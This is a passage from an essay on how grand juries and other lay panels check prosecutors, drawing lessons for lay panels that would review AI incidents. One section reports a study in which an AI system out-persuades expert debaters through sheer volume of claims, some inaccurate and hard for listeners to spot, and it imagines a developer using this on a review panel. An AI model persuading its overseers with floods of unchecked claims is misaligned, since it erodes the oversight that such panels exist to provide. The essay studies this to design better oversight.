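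It is not clear how much these reforms change decisions. A 2011 NACDL study of New York and Colorado made the case for reform, but the association had been campaigning for similar changes since 2000. Wachtler's ham-sandwich joke was about New York's grand juries, which already had most of these protections in 1985. A joke is poor evidence of a refusal rate, but it suggests that good rules on paper may not be enough. A better test would compare refusals in states with and without the reforms, and check how many of the refused cases were weak.

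### Who explains the law

Jurors can see all the relevant evidence and still approve a weak case if they misunderstand the standard for indictment. The prosecutor advises them on that standard, usually with no other lawyer there to object.

In the first prosecution of James Comey, the prosecutor apparently misstated the law to the grand jurors twice. A magistrate judge in Virginia reached that conclusion in November 2025, in an opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that explained why he was disclosing the grand jury materials to the defence. One remark suggested that Comey would have no right to stay silent at trial. The other suggested that the jurors need not rely only on the evidence in front of them, because the government would have more, and perhaps better, evidence by the time of trial. Jurors who believed the second remark could approve a case they thought was weak. The case collapsed that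 month for a different reason, when a judge ruled that the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful.

Just Security reports that a panel of three federal judges in Wyoming dismissed nine indictments after finding that the interim US attorney had described the defendants to grand jurors in "inflammatory and inappropriate" terms. Prosecutors could still seek the charges again. So judges can still act on some misconduct after *Williams*, but only if they learn of it.

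Hawaii has tried the most direct remedy. Since 1978 its constitution has required an independent lawyer, who cannot be a public employee, to advise each grand jury. The lawyer answers the jurors' legal questions but does not question witnesses or argue about the evidence. Fairfax recommends that other places consider something similar.

There seems to be no published comparison of refusals in Hawaii before and after the change. The arrangement also depends on jurors knowing when to ask. Jurors who heard that better evidence would arrive by the trial might not have realised there was anything to query. An adviser who listened to the prosecutor's instructions and could correct them without being asked would be more useful.

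Fairfax also recommends a cheaper reform, which is to record the prosecutor's legal instructions and give them to the defendant after an indictment. This would come too late to help the jurors in that case, but prosecutors might be more careful if they knew that a defence lawyer would read their words. The federal courts' model speech for judges to give new grand jurors says that, if the past is any guide, they can expect "candor, honesty, and good faith" from government attorneys. Just Security suggests that judges leave this out and emphasise the jurors' right to pursue a crime that the prosecutor would rather ignore.

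### Who chooses the case and when to vote

Grand jurors normally consider the suspects and charges the prosecutor has chosen. They can reject a felony charge as excessive, but they cannot replace it with a misdemeanour and send that to court themselves. They may ask the prosecutor to draft a different charge, but the prosecutor can refuse to sign it.

Prosecutors also control when the grand jury votes. Fairfax explains that they can informally poll the jurors before asking for a vote. If the jurors seem doubtful, the prosecutor can bring more evidence or withdraw the case. A withdrawal does not count as a refusal to indict, even when the jurors' doubts caused it, so the official statistics understate the grand jury's influence by an unknown amount.

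The prosecutor also controls the paperwork. After the Virginia jurors rejected one of the three charges against Comey, prosecutors removed it from the indictment, and the full grand jury never saw the final version, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Says Final Comey Indictment Wasn’t Seen by Grand Jury*. The Justice Department replied that the jurors had found probable cause for the other two charges and that deleting the third was lawful. If nothing else changed, the edit probably did no harm. But in autumn 2025 a Washington magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, refused an indictment that contained a charge prosecutors had never presented to the grand jury. The mistake was discovered from the record of the jurors' votes.

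Prosecutors are not supposed to choose the jurors. But Just Security recounts that a hearing in northern Illinois revealed that prosecutors had dismissed at least one dissenting juror during a case against anti-ICE protesters. The department then dropped the case. Removing a dissenter is an especially powerful way to control a grand jury because, unlike presenting evidence or giving legal advice, it changes the vote without persuading anyone.

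Congress partly addressed the prosecutor's control of the agenda in 1970, when it created special grand juries. These can sit for up to 36 months and can appeal to a more senior judge if a court tries to dismiss them early. If a member of the public reports an alleged crime to the US attorney and asks that the special grand jury be told, the US attorney must pass the allegation on. In 1985 a federal court in New York enforced this duty at the request of private citizens, but later courts have held that people generally cannot sue over it unless they have suffered an injury of their own. The public's right to bring a matter before the special grand jury is therefore hard to enforce if the prosecutor ignores it.

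### Asking another panel

When a grand jury refuses a charge, prosecutors can present it again, because the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same crime does not apply to grand juries, which do not hold trials. Prosecutors sometimes do this, according to Stanford Law School's *Grand Juries and the Justice Department’s Shifting Tactics*. The Justice Department requires the US attorney to approve presenting a charge again, but this internal check offers little protection when the US attorney is the one pressing for the charge.

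Repeated attempts can greatly weaken even a good panel. Let d again be the chance that a panel refuses a weak case, and suppose that each new panel decides independently. If the prosecutor is willing to try k times, the chance of eventually getting the charge approved is

1 − dᵏ

If each panel refuses nine in ten weak cases, a prosecutor with a weak case has a 10 per cent chance of approval on the first attempt and a 27 per cent chance within three attempts. If each panel refuses only half, the chance rises from 50 per cent to almost 88 per cent. These figures assume that panels decide independently. Real panels are not fully independent, because they hear similar evidence and come from the same population. A case that one panel refuses may therefore be refused again, as when three grand juries refused to indict Sydney Reid. But a prosecutor can also learn from each refusal and adjust the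 presentation.

New York limits how often a prosecutor can present the same charge to a grand jury. After a grand jury dismisses a charge, the prosecutor needs a judge's permission to present it again, and a second dismissal is final. This leaves room for new evidence without letting the prosecutor keep trying grand juries until one indicts.

The new notice rules in Washington and northern Illinois are a weaker remedy. After the failed attempt to indict six members of Congress, the chief federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, ordered that the magistrate judge on duty be told when a grand jury declines to indict, even if the case began as a grand jury investigation with no earlier charge. He cited consistency and transparency, and the order lasts 120 days and could become permanent, according to NBC News' *Federal judge in D.C. issues new grand jury policy*. CREW argues that without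 notice, people may not know that prosecutors are taking their cases to one grand jury after another.

Notifying the court of a grand jury's refusal can allow someone to object to a second attempt, though it does not prevent one. In one example from September 2025, a Washington grand jury refused to indict a man against whom prosecutors had already filed a criminal complaint, so the existing rules required a report to the court. The court held an emergency hearing that afternoon. When prosecutors returned three days later with an indictment from a different grand jury, the court already knew about the refusal.

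### Moving to another court's grand jury

The man was Kevontae Stewart, whom prosecutors had accused of possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. After the federal grand jury refused to indict him, they took the same federal charge to a grand jury of the Superior Court, Washington's local court, which approved it. Prosecutors then took the indictment back to the federal court, where Faruqui was the magistrate judge on duty.

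Faruqui called the move "unseemly" and an "end run" around the federal grand jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rebukes Prosecutors For ‘Unseemly’ Grand Jury Maneuver* (2025). On 9 October he refused to accept the indictment. In his order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Stewart* (2025), he noted that the court had received more than 5,000 indictments since 2005 and that prosecutors had never before brought it one from a local grand jury after a federal grand jury had refused to indict. Under the federal rules, a "court" must summon the grand jury, and "court" means a federal judge. Superior Court judges don't fit that definition, so Faruqui concluded that their grand jury could not return a federal indictment.

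He also thought the local panel might be easier to persuade. Local grand juries in Washington sit for 25 days and hear a huge number of cases that begin with an arrest, often with only one witness. Federal grand juries sit for much longer and hear fewer, more complex cases, which arguably gives them more time to test the evidence. He wrote that prosecutors could have tried another federal grand jury, and asked why they were afraid to.

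The prosecutors replied that taking federal cases to local grand juries was lawful and that they had done so for more than 35 years, according to ABA Journal's *Chief judge in DC admonishes Pirro’s office to be civil in court*. This doesn't really answer the objection, because using a local grand jury from the start is different from using one to escape a refusal, and none of the judges Faruqui consulted could remember prosecutors doing the latter. When it asked Boasberg to review the order, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) made the better point that Faruqui himself had found probable cause for the federal charge. The local jurors may therefore have applied the legal standard correctly, and the federal jurors may have refused a case that met it.

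Boasberg overruled Faruqui on 20 November in *United States of America v. Stewart*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He agreed that magistrate judges can reject a plainly invalid indictment. Otherwise, he reasoned, they would have to accept one from a grand jury in an entirely different jurisdiction. But he found this indictment valid because a 1970 law lets any grand jury serving in Washington consider cases for either court. Faruqui had relied on a later change to the federal rules, which Boasberg considered stylistic and said did not affect this arrangement.

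Stewart appealed, and on 9 December Boasberg paused the prosecution. Boasberg (2025) acknowledged in *United States v. Stewart* that the legal question was close, and Stewart could suffer irreparable harm if the case went ahead on an indictment that later proved invalid. The list of filings in NACDL's *United States v. Stewart* ends with this pause, with no decision from the appeals court. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Questions Prosecutors’ Charging Move in Pipe Bomber Case* reports that prosecutors made a similar move later that month in a case about pipe bombs.

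Washington is unusual in having two grand juries that can arguably approve the same federal charge, so few other prosecutors could use this option. More generally, a refusal is a weak check if the presenter can take the same proposal to another body. A simple remedy would be to require the prosecutor to get permission from the first panel's court before trying again in any court.

### Charging without a grand jury

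Prosecutors can also try to bypass the grand jury by filing the charge themselves in a document called an information, as the attorney general of New York did with Zenger. Federal prosecutors may still use one for a misdemeanour. For a felony, they normally do so only when the defendant has given up the right to a grand jury, often as part of a plea deal.

On 5 October 2026 prosecutors filed an information against Comey without his agreement. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026) reports that they filed it under seal and that it contains two Espionage Act counts over an alleged leak of defence information to the *New York Times*. The alleged leak took place exactly ten years earlier, and the law sets a ten-year limit for such charges. A Justice Department spokesperson told CBS News that prosecutors filed the document to meet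 that limit (*DOJ takes steps to charge James Comey again*).

The legal dispute is about whether an information can meet the deadline. The law allows ten years for an "indictment" to be found, and only a grand jury can approve an indictment. The law professor Jack Goldsmith therefore thinks the prosecutors are too late, as he explains in *DOJ's Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser* (2026). Prosecutors have hinted at another way to meet the deadline. They told the court that a grand jury would receive evidence covering events in 2017, which might bring a new indictment within the ten years.

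At a hearing on 30 October, Comey's lawyers asked Judge Trevor McFadden to dismiss the case immediately, arguing that it was unfair to leave Comey under threat after the time limit had passed. CP24's *U.S. judge puts off decision in Comey case* (2026) reports that McFadden put off his decision so that prosecutors could continue to seek an indictment. He was not sure they would get one, remarking that indictments are harder to get these days.

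The former US attorney Joyce Vance infers that the case was too weak to put before a grand jury, and in *Another Really Bad Day in Court for Trump* (2026) she points to the Hutchinson refusal as the explanation. That is plausible, but Goldsmith allows that incompetence may also have played a part, and there is no public record of a grand jury refusing this particular charge. The information may gain prosecutors time, and they have already used it to accuse Comey publicly, but without his agreement they cannot take the felony charges to trial until a grand jury approves them.

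### Whether independence is a fiction

*Behind the Gray Door* argues that the independent grand jury described in *Williams* no longer exists. In its view, the Supreme Court relied on a fictional independence to stop judges from giving the grand jury real independence. The article also explains why the courts might tolerate this. The justice system can hold elaborate trials for a few defendants because most plead guilty after a quick indictment, and secrecy stops the public from seeing the contrast. The article proposes opening routine sessions to the public while keeping real investigations secret.

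But the history in the article suggests that jurors' dependence on the prosecutor is not inevitable. In 1868 Chief Justice Salmon Chase told grand jurors not to be satisfied with the cases that others brought them, and to call officials for questioning. In 1979 the federal handbook still told jurors that they alone decided how many witnesses to hear. Five years later, jurors were instructed that the US attorney would advise them on which witnesses to call. Better instructions might help to reverse jurors' passivity if official instructions helped to cause it.

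Fairfax thinks the grand jury can recover much of its independence through the legal adviser, disclosure of evidence that favours the accused, and better education of jurors. He also values the jurors' view of whether a charge is appropriate, which a judge checking for probable cause would not supply. Ric Simmons, in *Re-examining the Grand Jury* (2002), puts more weight on this democratic role and less on the jurors' ability to judge whether evidence is legally sufficient. Kevin Washburn's *Restoring the Grand Jury* (2008) proposes drawing jurors from smaller areas, so that they know the neighbourhoods where the alleged crimes took place. Medieval jurors relied on such knowledge, and it would give a panel some information that the prosecutor had not selected.

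These reformers disagree with the sceptics partly about what the grand jury is for. If its main job is to detect legally insufficient evidence, the community's view does not help much, and Leipold doubts that lay people can do this under any procedure. If its job is also to refuse charges that are lawful but excessive, the refusals since 2025 suggest that ordinary jurors can do that without new rules.

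Premise 2 is therefore partly right. A prosecutor who chooses the evidence and explains the law can get a weak case approved, and jurors may have no way of noticing. But if the prosecutors in Stewart's case had fully controlled the first grand jury, they would not have needed another court's. No one has the figures to show how much the approval rate would fall if prosecutors lost some of their control. New York and Hawaii have changed the rules, but there are no comparable data on refusals and weak cases.

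### A checklist for any panel

The questions below apply to any panel that reviews someone else's proposal. The answers do not simply add up to a score, because a presenter who keeps one way to control the panel can cancel several safeguards. A panel needs protection both before and after it votes. An independent adviser is of little use if the presenter can take a refused proposal to a second panel that has no such adviser, and making refusals final helps little if the panel has seen only part of the evidence.

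| Lever | Question to ask | Remedy tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Must the presenter disclose known evidence against the proposal, and can anyone else submit it? | Disclosure duties in several states; New Mexico's procedure for suspects |
| Second-hand evidence | Can the panel question people with direct knowledge? | New York's rules of evidence, with a judge's review |
| Legal advice | Does someone independent explain the standard and correct mistakes? | Hawaii's independent lawyer; recorded instructions |
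| Agenda | Can the panel take up a matter that the presenter has not brought? | Special grand juries, though the public's right is hard to enforce |
| Timing | Can the presenter sound out the panel and withdraw before a vote? | A record of every case opened, including those withdrawn |
| Membership | Can the presenter choose or remove members? | Random selection, with removal only by a judge |
| Final wording | Can the presenter change the proposal after the vote? | A check of the final text against the record of votes |
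| Another attempt | How often can the presenter try again, and who must agree? | New York's limit of one more attempt, with a judge's permission |
| Another body | Can the presenter get the same approval elsewhere? | One court to control all further attempts |
| Bypass | Can the presenter act without the panel's approval? | A legal bar on acting until the panel approves |
| Secrecy | Who learns that the panel has refused? | Notice to a judge, as in Washington and northern Illinois |

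## Whether lay people can judge a technical or legal question

According to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, the approvals result from the prosecutor's control. If so, the designer of a panel on AI could address the problem by taking control away from the presenter. But Leipold thinks grand jurors fail because they have to answer a question that lay people are not equipped to answer, and would fail even if they were fully independent. If the same is true of AI, a lay panel could have every safeguard in the checklist and still approve whatever it was shown.

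### Why grand jurors might have good reason to defer

Leipold argues that grand jurors lack the experience to judge whether evidence reaches the threshold of probable cause. They hear only one version of events, so they rarely have conflicting facts to sort out and can only judge whether that version is sufficient. The prosecutor, who is the only lawyer in the room, has already concluded that it is. Even an independent-minded juror therefore has no rational basis for disagreeing. Prosecutors can foresee this, so the prospect of a refusal does not stop them from bringing weak cases.

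He adds that this does not make the jurors a rubber stamp. But a panel that cannot tell a bad case from a good one will approve both, even if its members are conscientious. The difference matters for reform because it is easier to protect jurors from pressure than to teach them what the evidence in a fraud case normally looks like.

Most of his evidence comes from comparing grand jurors with other people who make similar decisions. Trial jurors also apply a legal standard, but they mainly choose between two competing accounts, and people can spot an unreliable witness without legal training. If the facts are undisputed and could not prove guilt, the judge acquits instead of leaving the decision to the jury. Grand jurors have to decide the kind of legal question that the judge decides at trial.

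Police officers without law degrees decide whether there is probable cause every time they make an arrest. But they have training and see many cases. When they arrest someone without a warrant, a judicial officer also normally has to review the decision within 48 hours. Nobody reviews a grand jury's finding in this way. Prosecutors can even obtain a valid indictment after a magistrate has found no probable cause.

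In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Supreme Court let court clerks who were not lawyers issue arrest warrants for minor offences such as trespass, partly because grand jurors decide probable cause every day. Leipold points out that this reasoning assumes grand jurors are competent and so cannot help to prove it. He contrasts *Shadwick* with *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), in which the Court required only that a teacher's search of a pupil be reasonable, so that teachers would not have to learn "the niceties of probable cause". Grand jurors have to apply those niceties to tax and securities fraud.

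Jurors might learn with practice, but most don't get much. In 1990 and 1991 the average federal grand jury held about 14 sessions a year of 5.4 hours each, or roughly 75 hours. Even if that were enough, jurors would still be inexperienced when they indicted people in the first few weeks.

The argument is weaker on how complex the cases are. Leipold puts more than half of the cases that US attorneys filed in 1992 into categories he considers more complicated than ordinary street crime. But these categories include immigration and drug dealing, where the evidence may be only a deportation record or a bag of cocaine.

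His account also does not easily explain the history of refusals. Lay people did not become much less capable between 1984 and 2016, yet the refusal rate fell. Leipold cites 68 refusals and 17,419 indictments for fiscal 1984, a rate of 0.39 per cent, about 35 times the rate in 2016. Washington had 16 refusals and 841 indictments from 1992 to June 1994, a rate of almost 1.9 per cent. The older figures count indictments rather than people, they may include refusals that prosecutors later reversed, and prosecutors apparently wanted some of the refusals. These differences could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. Something besides the jurors' abilities must have changed, perhaps how carefully prosecutors screened their cases. Leipold himself thinks approval rates prove little, so his argument has to depend on the comparisons.

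### The juror who noticed a missing element

The former Washington grand juror who wrote for Marquette Law School, now a law professor, describes a small-scale test of the argument. About twenty years ago, the juror's panel sat from eight to four every weekday for five weeks. It refused to indict only once, on one of several charges against a defendant.

Every crime has elements, the separate facts that the prosecution must prove. Theft, for instance, roughly requires that someone took property, that it belonged to somebody else, and that the taker meant to keep it. A juror with no legal training compared each element of each charge with the evidence and noticed that one element had no evidence to support it. The writer, the only practising lawyer on the panel, had missed this and blames fatigue.

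So Leipold goes too far when he says that jurors have no benchmark, because this juror had the list of elements and used it better than the lawyer did. But she found that evidence was missing, which is easier than judging whether evidence is sufficient. On sufficiency, the account supports Leipold. The panel voted to indict if the government had some evidence on every element, and the dissenters almost never came close to blocking a charge. The panel would probably have accepted a thin or unreliable piece of evidence.

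This is one person's recollection, and nobody knows how many other flawed charges the panel approved. The panel also had far more practice than most panels do, and the refusal came towards the end of its service. The post describes it as a federal grand jury, but five weeks of daily sittings match the term of Washington's local grand juries. Those mostly hear simpler cases, and the same method might not have worked on a complicated fraud.

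Still, a panel on AI could easily copy the method. Suppose the rule for incidents like the deleted client records required a company to tell the client within two days, describe the loss accurately, and suspend the software agent until the cause was known. Members could take these requirements one at a time and ask what evidence there was for each. They would do much worse if asked only whether the company had responded adequately.

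### What happened and whether it was acceptable

In a footnote, Leipold concedes that juries are well suited to deciding whether someone acted reasonably in the circumstances. He objects only to asking them whether evidence crosses a technical threshold. For AI, the corresponding distinction is between judging whether someone's conduct met a stated norm and diagnosing what happened.

A panel of 20 people chosen by lot would add nothing to a good engineer's work on why the agent deleted the records. The agent might have misread an instruction, or an engineer might have given it permissions it should not have had, and finding the cause means reading logs and perhaps rerunning the task. Whether the company should have told its client sooner is a question about a norm, on which the engineer has no special authority. The engineer may also be too used to the industry's habits to see them as a client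 would.

Grand jurors have made such judgements even in highly technical cases. One panel heard more than two years of evidence about alleged environmental crimes at the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant. Leipold recounts that the jurors refused to return an indictment that named the company, Rockwell International, but no individuals. The refusal apparently had nothing to do with weak evidence against the company. In 1991 a New York grand jury refused to indict a doctor who had helped a leukaemia patient to die and written about it in a medical journal.

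Leipold thinks this sense of fairness is the only real screening that grand juries do, but he is wary of it. Jurors can use the same power to protect a popular police officer who has abused an unpopular victim, and because they meet in secret and give no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether they acted out of mercy or prejudice. A panel on AI should therefore have to say which norm it applied and how the conduct met or broke it.

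The two kinds of question are not always easy to separate. If the company kept the agent running because its engineers thought the fault could not recur, the panel can't judge that decision without knowing whether the engineers had good grounds. Independent specialists could establish the facts first and set out where they disagree, so that the panel only has to apply the norm. If the case depends on a disagreement between specialists, the panel has to choose between two accounts, much as trial jurors do. Jurors can often see when an expert dodges a question, but it is less clear that they can tell which of two confident engineers is right.

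This also shows how much Leipold's explanation depends on the one he wants to replace. He says that jurors would be doing what they do best if they heard conflicting evidence, and that without opposing sides they will protect the accused in name only. So their incompetence results partly from a procedure that lets them hear only one side. He is right, though, that independence alone is not enough. A neutral lawyer could correct the prosecutor's mistakes, but if that lawyer also recommended refusing to indict, the jurors would merely be following a different lawyer. To get both expertise and independence, he suggests choosing grand jurors at random from among lawyers, though he admits that hardly anyone would support this. A panel of randomly chosen AI engineers would have the same appeal, but many of them would work for the companies under review or hope to.

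### Four tasks for a panel

A designer could give a lay panel on AI any of four tasks, and they call for different abilities.

| Task | Example from the deleted records | Does it suit lay people? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values | How much risk to clients' data is acceptable in return for faster service? | Yes. It depends on what people want, and there is time to discuss it. |
| Diagnosing an incident | Why did the agent delete the records? | No. It takes specialists, often working fast, and the details may be dangerous to share. |
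| Choosing an emergency response | Should the company shut down every copy of the agent tonight? | Not on the night, but a panel could set limits on emergency action beforehand. |
| Reviewing legitimacy | Did the company act properly, given what it knew? | Only if the facts and the norm are already clear. |

The public shares few norms about AI incidents yet, so lay people may struggle to review legitimacy, which means judging whether an institution kept to shared norms. Most people would agree that a company should be honest with its client, but they probably have no settled view on how long it may keep running a faulty agent while it investigates. Without a written norm, panel members would be in the position that Leipold describes, and would tend to defer to whoever told them what companies normally do.

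Establishing the facts is also difficult. To apply the phrase "given what it knew", the panel must find out what the engineers knew and how likely the fault was to recur, which again requires diagnosing the fault. The company also wants a particular answer and holds most of the records. A panel that sets values faces none of these difficulties, so success at that task is weak evidence that lay people could review a company's conduct.

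A panel that had set the values in advance could at least supply the missing norm. The review panel could then apply a rule the public had helped write, instead of inventing one when it already knew how badly things had turned out.

### Two British juries on accuracy and explanation

Several countries have used citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear witnesses for a few days and then advise on a policy question. Two early juries on AI met in February 2019, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each had 18 members and sat for five days. A health research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned them to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the decisions less accurate.

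van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe the design. The organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants so that the juries roughly matched the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment, as well as in how comfortable they were with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 plus expenses. Three outsiders with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias. According to the Jefferson Center, the American non-profit that helped to run the juries, the first two days covered how AI works and what the law requires, and two experts argued opposite sides of the question.

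The jurors then considered four uses of AI. For each, they chose among a system that was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, one that matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one that beat the expert and explained almost nothing. The table gives the combined votes.

| Use of AI | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | Almost no explanation, most accurate |
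|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing between a charge and rehabilitation for minor offences | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors had sensible reasons for treating these cases differently. Some compared a kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know about the win but not the order in which the balls came up. But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. The jurors also noticed a technical problem. Only people who are well enough receive kidneys, so a system trained on past transplants would have little data on sicker patients who might still benefit.

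Because both juries heard the same evidence, they also give a rare indication of how consistent lay panels are. They voted similarly on three of the four uses. On job applicants, though, 14 of the 18 people in Coventry chose the middle option, while the Manchester jury split evenly among all three. A panel's decision on that question could therefore have depended on the city where it sat.

The votes may partly reflect the choice of witnesses. In the medical cases, jurors heard from people close to the patients, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the other two cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the comparison. The Jefferson Center describes recruitment as random, but the organisers chose only from people who had applied,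 mostly through a job website.

More importantly for a review panel, the jurors did no diagnosis and never had to decide whether a developer's claim about accuracy was true. The organisers told them how accurate each system was, and chose the figures to make the choice clear rather than to match real products. The jurors did show that lay people can learn enough about AI in a week to weigh one value against another, and the regulator used their conclusions in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

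### A Brussels jury on who should lose power

A jury in Brussels considered the harder question of how an AI system should share out electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), who helped to organise the jury, describe it with unusual frankness in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. An algorithm selected 20 people from about 100 volunteers to reflect the city's population. They were to be paid to attend three eight-hour weekend sessions. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last.

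The jurors spent about a third of their time learning from the expert witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. They also wrote stories about the future, ranked types of household by priority and debated which of two fictional households should keep its power. They finished with seven principles. The system should meet everyone's basic needs, favour disadvantaged people, check a household's situation before cutting it off, exclude discriminatory data, collect as little data as possible, be open to audit in plain language, and take users' objections into account.

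Some of these could serve as norms for a later review. An investigator could find out whether the system had cut off a household without checking its situation. It would be much harder to judge whether it had favoured disadvantaged people enough, and in a severe shortage nothing could guarantee everyone's basic needs. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list looks much like the abstract principles that experts produce without public involvement. One reason is that the system did not exist, so nobody could answer the jurors when they kept asking what data it would use and how it would decide.

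The organisers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror objected afterwards that "your process has a lot of bias on a lot of different levels". So even well-meaning academics with no product to sell steered jurors away from the most important question, and a developer presenting its own system would have a much stronger motive to do so.

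Attendance fell, and fewer than half of those selected attended the final session. Those who stayed may have differed from those who left. A panel with power over AI decisions would therefore probably need a quorum, as a grand jury has, and its members would need some legal duty to attend.

The British and Brussels juries all advised on policy. No company stood to lose a product or pay a fine because of their conclusions, and the witnesses had little reason to hide anything. These juries are therefore fairly good evidence that lay people can set values for AI, but they do not show how a panel would cope with a party that wanted to win.

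### What happens when a skilled persuader is the only one talking

Research on persuasion provides better evidence on that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

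The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

The most worrying finding for a lay panel is that listeners could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A developer could use AI to prepare a fluent presentation with hundreds of claims about its safety tests, and panel members who heard nothing else would probably be impressed by the quantity and miss the errors. This supports Leipold's view that people who hear only one side have little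 to judge it by.

But the experiments were quite different from a panel's work. Participants chatted alone, usually for about 14 minutes, with no documents to check. They gave opinions on policy rather than deciding whether a company had followed a rule. Discussion among panel members might expose some false claims, as when the Washington juror noticed the missing element, but it could also spread a persuasive mistake.

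The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading would not help a panel that votes on the day of the presentation. Waiting a week or two might help a little, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how quickly the effect faded in the first weeks.

An opposing presenter would give the panel a second account to compare, but the study did not test this, and two presenters with AI tools could overwhelm the members with twice as many claims. It would be safer to limit the length of each presentation and have independent specialists check the main factual claims before the panel hears them. The members could then spend their time judging whether the company's conduct met the norm.

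## Reviewing a decision not to act

A lay panel that judges conduct well still needs some way to act on its judgement. A grand jury's vote matters because a prosecutor needs its permission to proceed. But if the client whose records the software agent deleted complains to a regulator, and the regulator closes the file without investigating, the panel has no proposal to refuse.

Many complaints about AI, like this one, are about a failure to act. A company keeps a faulty system running, for example, or a regulator never asks for the safety test results. A veto doesn't help, because it leaves in place the situation that prompted the complaint. Even grand jurors who caught every weak case (a d of 1 in the earlier formula) could do nothing for this client.

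Forcing an official to act takes more procedures and resources than stopping one. Someone other than the official who dropped the case must be able to bring it to the panel. The panel may need evidence that nobody has collected. Someone must also carry out the panel's order, which is a problem if the only people with the staff and legal powers to do so are the ones who didn't want to act.

A panel that wrongly compels a charge puts an innocent person on trial against the advice of the officials who investigated, whereas one that wrongly blocks a charge may let a guilty person go free.

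### How a Prosecution Review Commission works

Since 1948, Japan has had lay panels, called Prosecution Review Commissions, that review prosecutors' decisions not to charge suspects. American officials in the post-war occupation wanted to weaken Japanese prosecutors, who alone could bring criminal charges. As Fukurai (2011) recounts in *Japan's Prosecutorial Review Commissions*, one officer drafted a close copy of the American grand jury, with 12 members, ten of whom would have to approve any serious charge. Thomas Blakemore, an American lawyer who had studied in Tokyo, objected to imposing a foreign institution, and his alternative became the commissions. Reviewing decisions not to charge suits Japan because its courts convict nearly everyone prosecutors charge, so a suspect's best chance of escaping punishment comes before trial.

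If Japanese prosecutors decided not to charge the bank clerk, a customer who had lost money could complain to the local commission, whose 11 members are voters chosen by lot to serve for six months. A commission can also take up a case itself, but rarely does. In 2025, the commissions received the cases of 2,196 suspects, including 26 taken up on their own initiative, according to the Courts of Japan's *Cases Handled by the Prosecution Review Commissions*. The members meet in private and can question the prosecutors, call witnesses and consult experts before they choose one of three findings.

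| Finding | Votes needed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Not charging was proper | 6 of 11 | The case ends |
| Not charging was improper | 6 of 11 | Prosecutors reconsider, and can end the case by refusing again |
| A charge is proper | 8 of 11 | Prosecutors reconsider, and a second refusal returns the case to the commission |

Until May 2009 even the strongest finding was only advice, and prosecutors often ignored it. A Japanese law passed in 2004 took effect that month and added a second stage. If at least eight members find that a charge is proper, prosecutors have three months to reconsider, which they can extend by up to three more. If they still won't charge, they explain why to the commission, as Yang describes in *Trust the People or Business as Usual*. If at least eight members again vote for a charge, the decision is binding. A court then appoints practising lawyers to run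 the prosecution, so the case doesn't depend on the people who twice rejected it.

The commission may engage a lawyer as its legal adviser for the first review and must have one for the second. The adviser explains the law and helps the members organise the evidence and the issues. This is stronger protection than Hawaii's, because the members don't have to know when to ask for help. Unlike a prosecutor, the adviser also has no decision of their own to defend.

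Requiring two votes makes it hard to compel a charge. Any four members can block one at either stage. Members serve only six months, so different people may cast the second vote. If a borderline case had an even chance of getting eight votes each time, and the two outcomes were independent, it would have a one-in-four chance of passing both. An American prosecutor who tries one grand jury after another needs only one to indict, whereas overruling a Japanese prosecutor's decision not to charge requires winning both votes.

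Members' names are confidential, which matters when a panel can put powerful people on trial. But in Iwakuni, in western Japan, someone mistakenly sent a petitioner a document naming all 11 members of a commission, according to Jiji Press' *Names of Japanese Prosecution Inquest Panel Leaked* (2026).

### How often commissions disagree with prosecutors

In 2025 commissions closed the cases of 2,220 suspects. They found that not charging was proper for 1,844 and improper for 123, and that a charge was proper for two. The other 251 cases ended in some other way, such as a dismissed complaint or a transfer. Commissions therefore agreed with the prosecutors in 94 per cent of the cases where they reached a finding.

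The commissions usually agreed with the prosecutor, but they disagreed in 6.3 per cent of cases, more than 500 times the rate at which American grand juries refused to indict in 2016. The comparison is loose, because every commission case begins with someone who thinks the prosecutor was wrong, or with members who suspect it. Many complaints may be hopeless, and most American indictments may be sound. Still, lay people who hear from a dissatisfied party and have their own lawyer evidently don't approve every decision.

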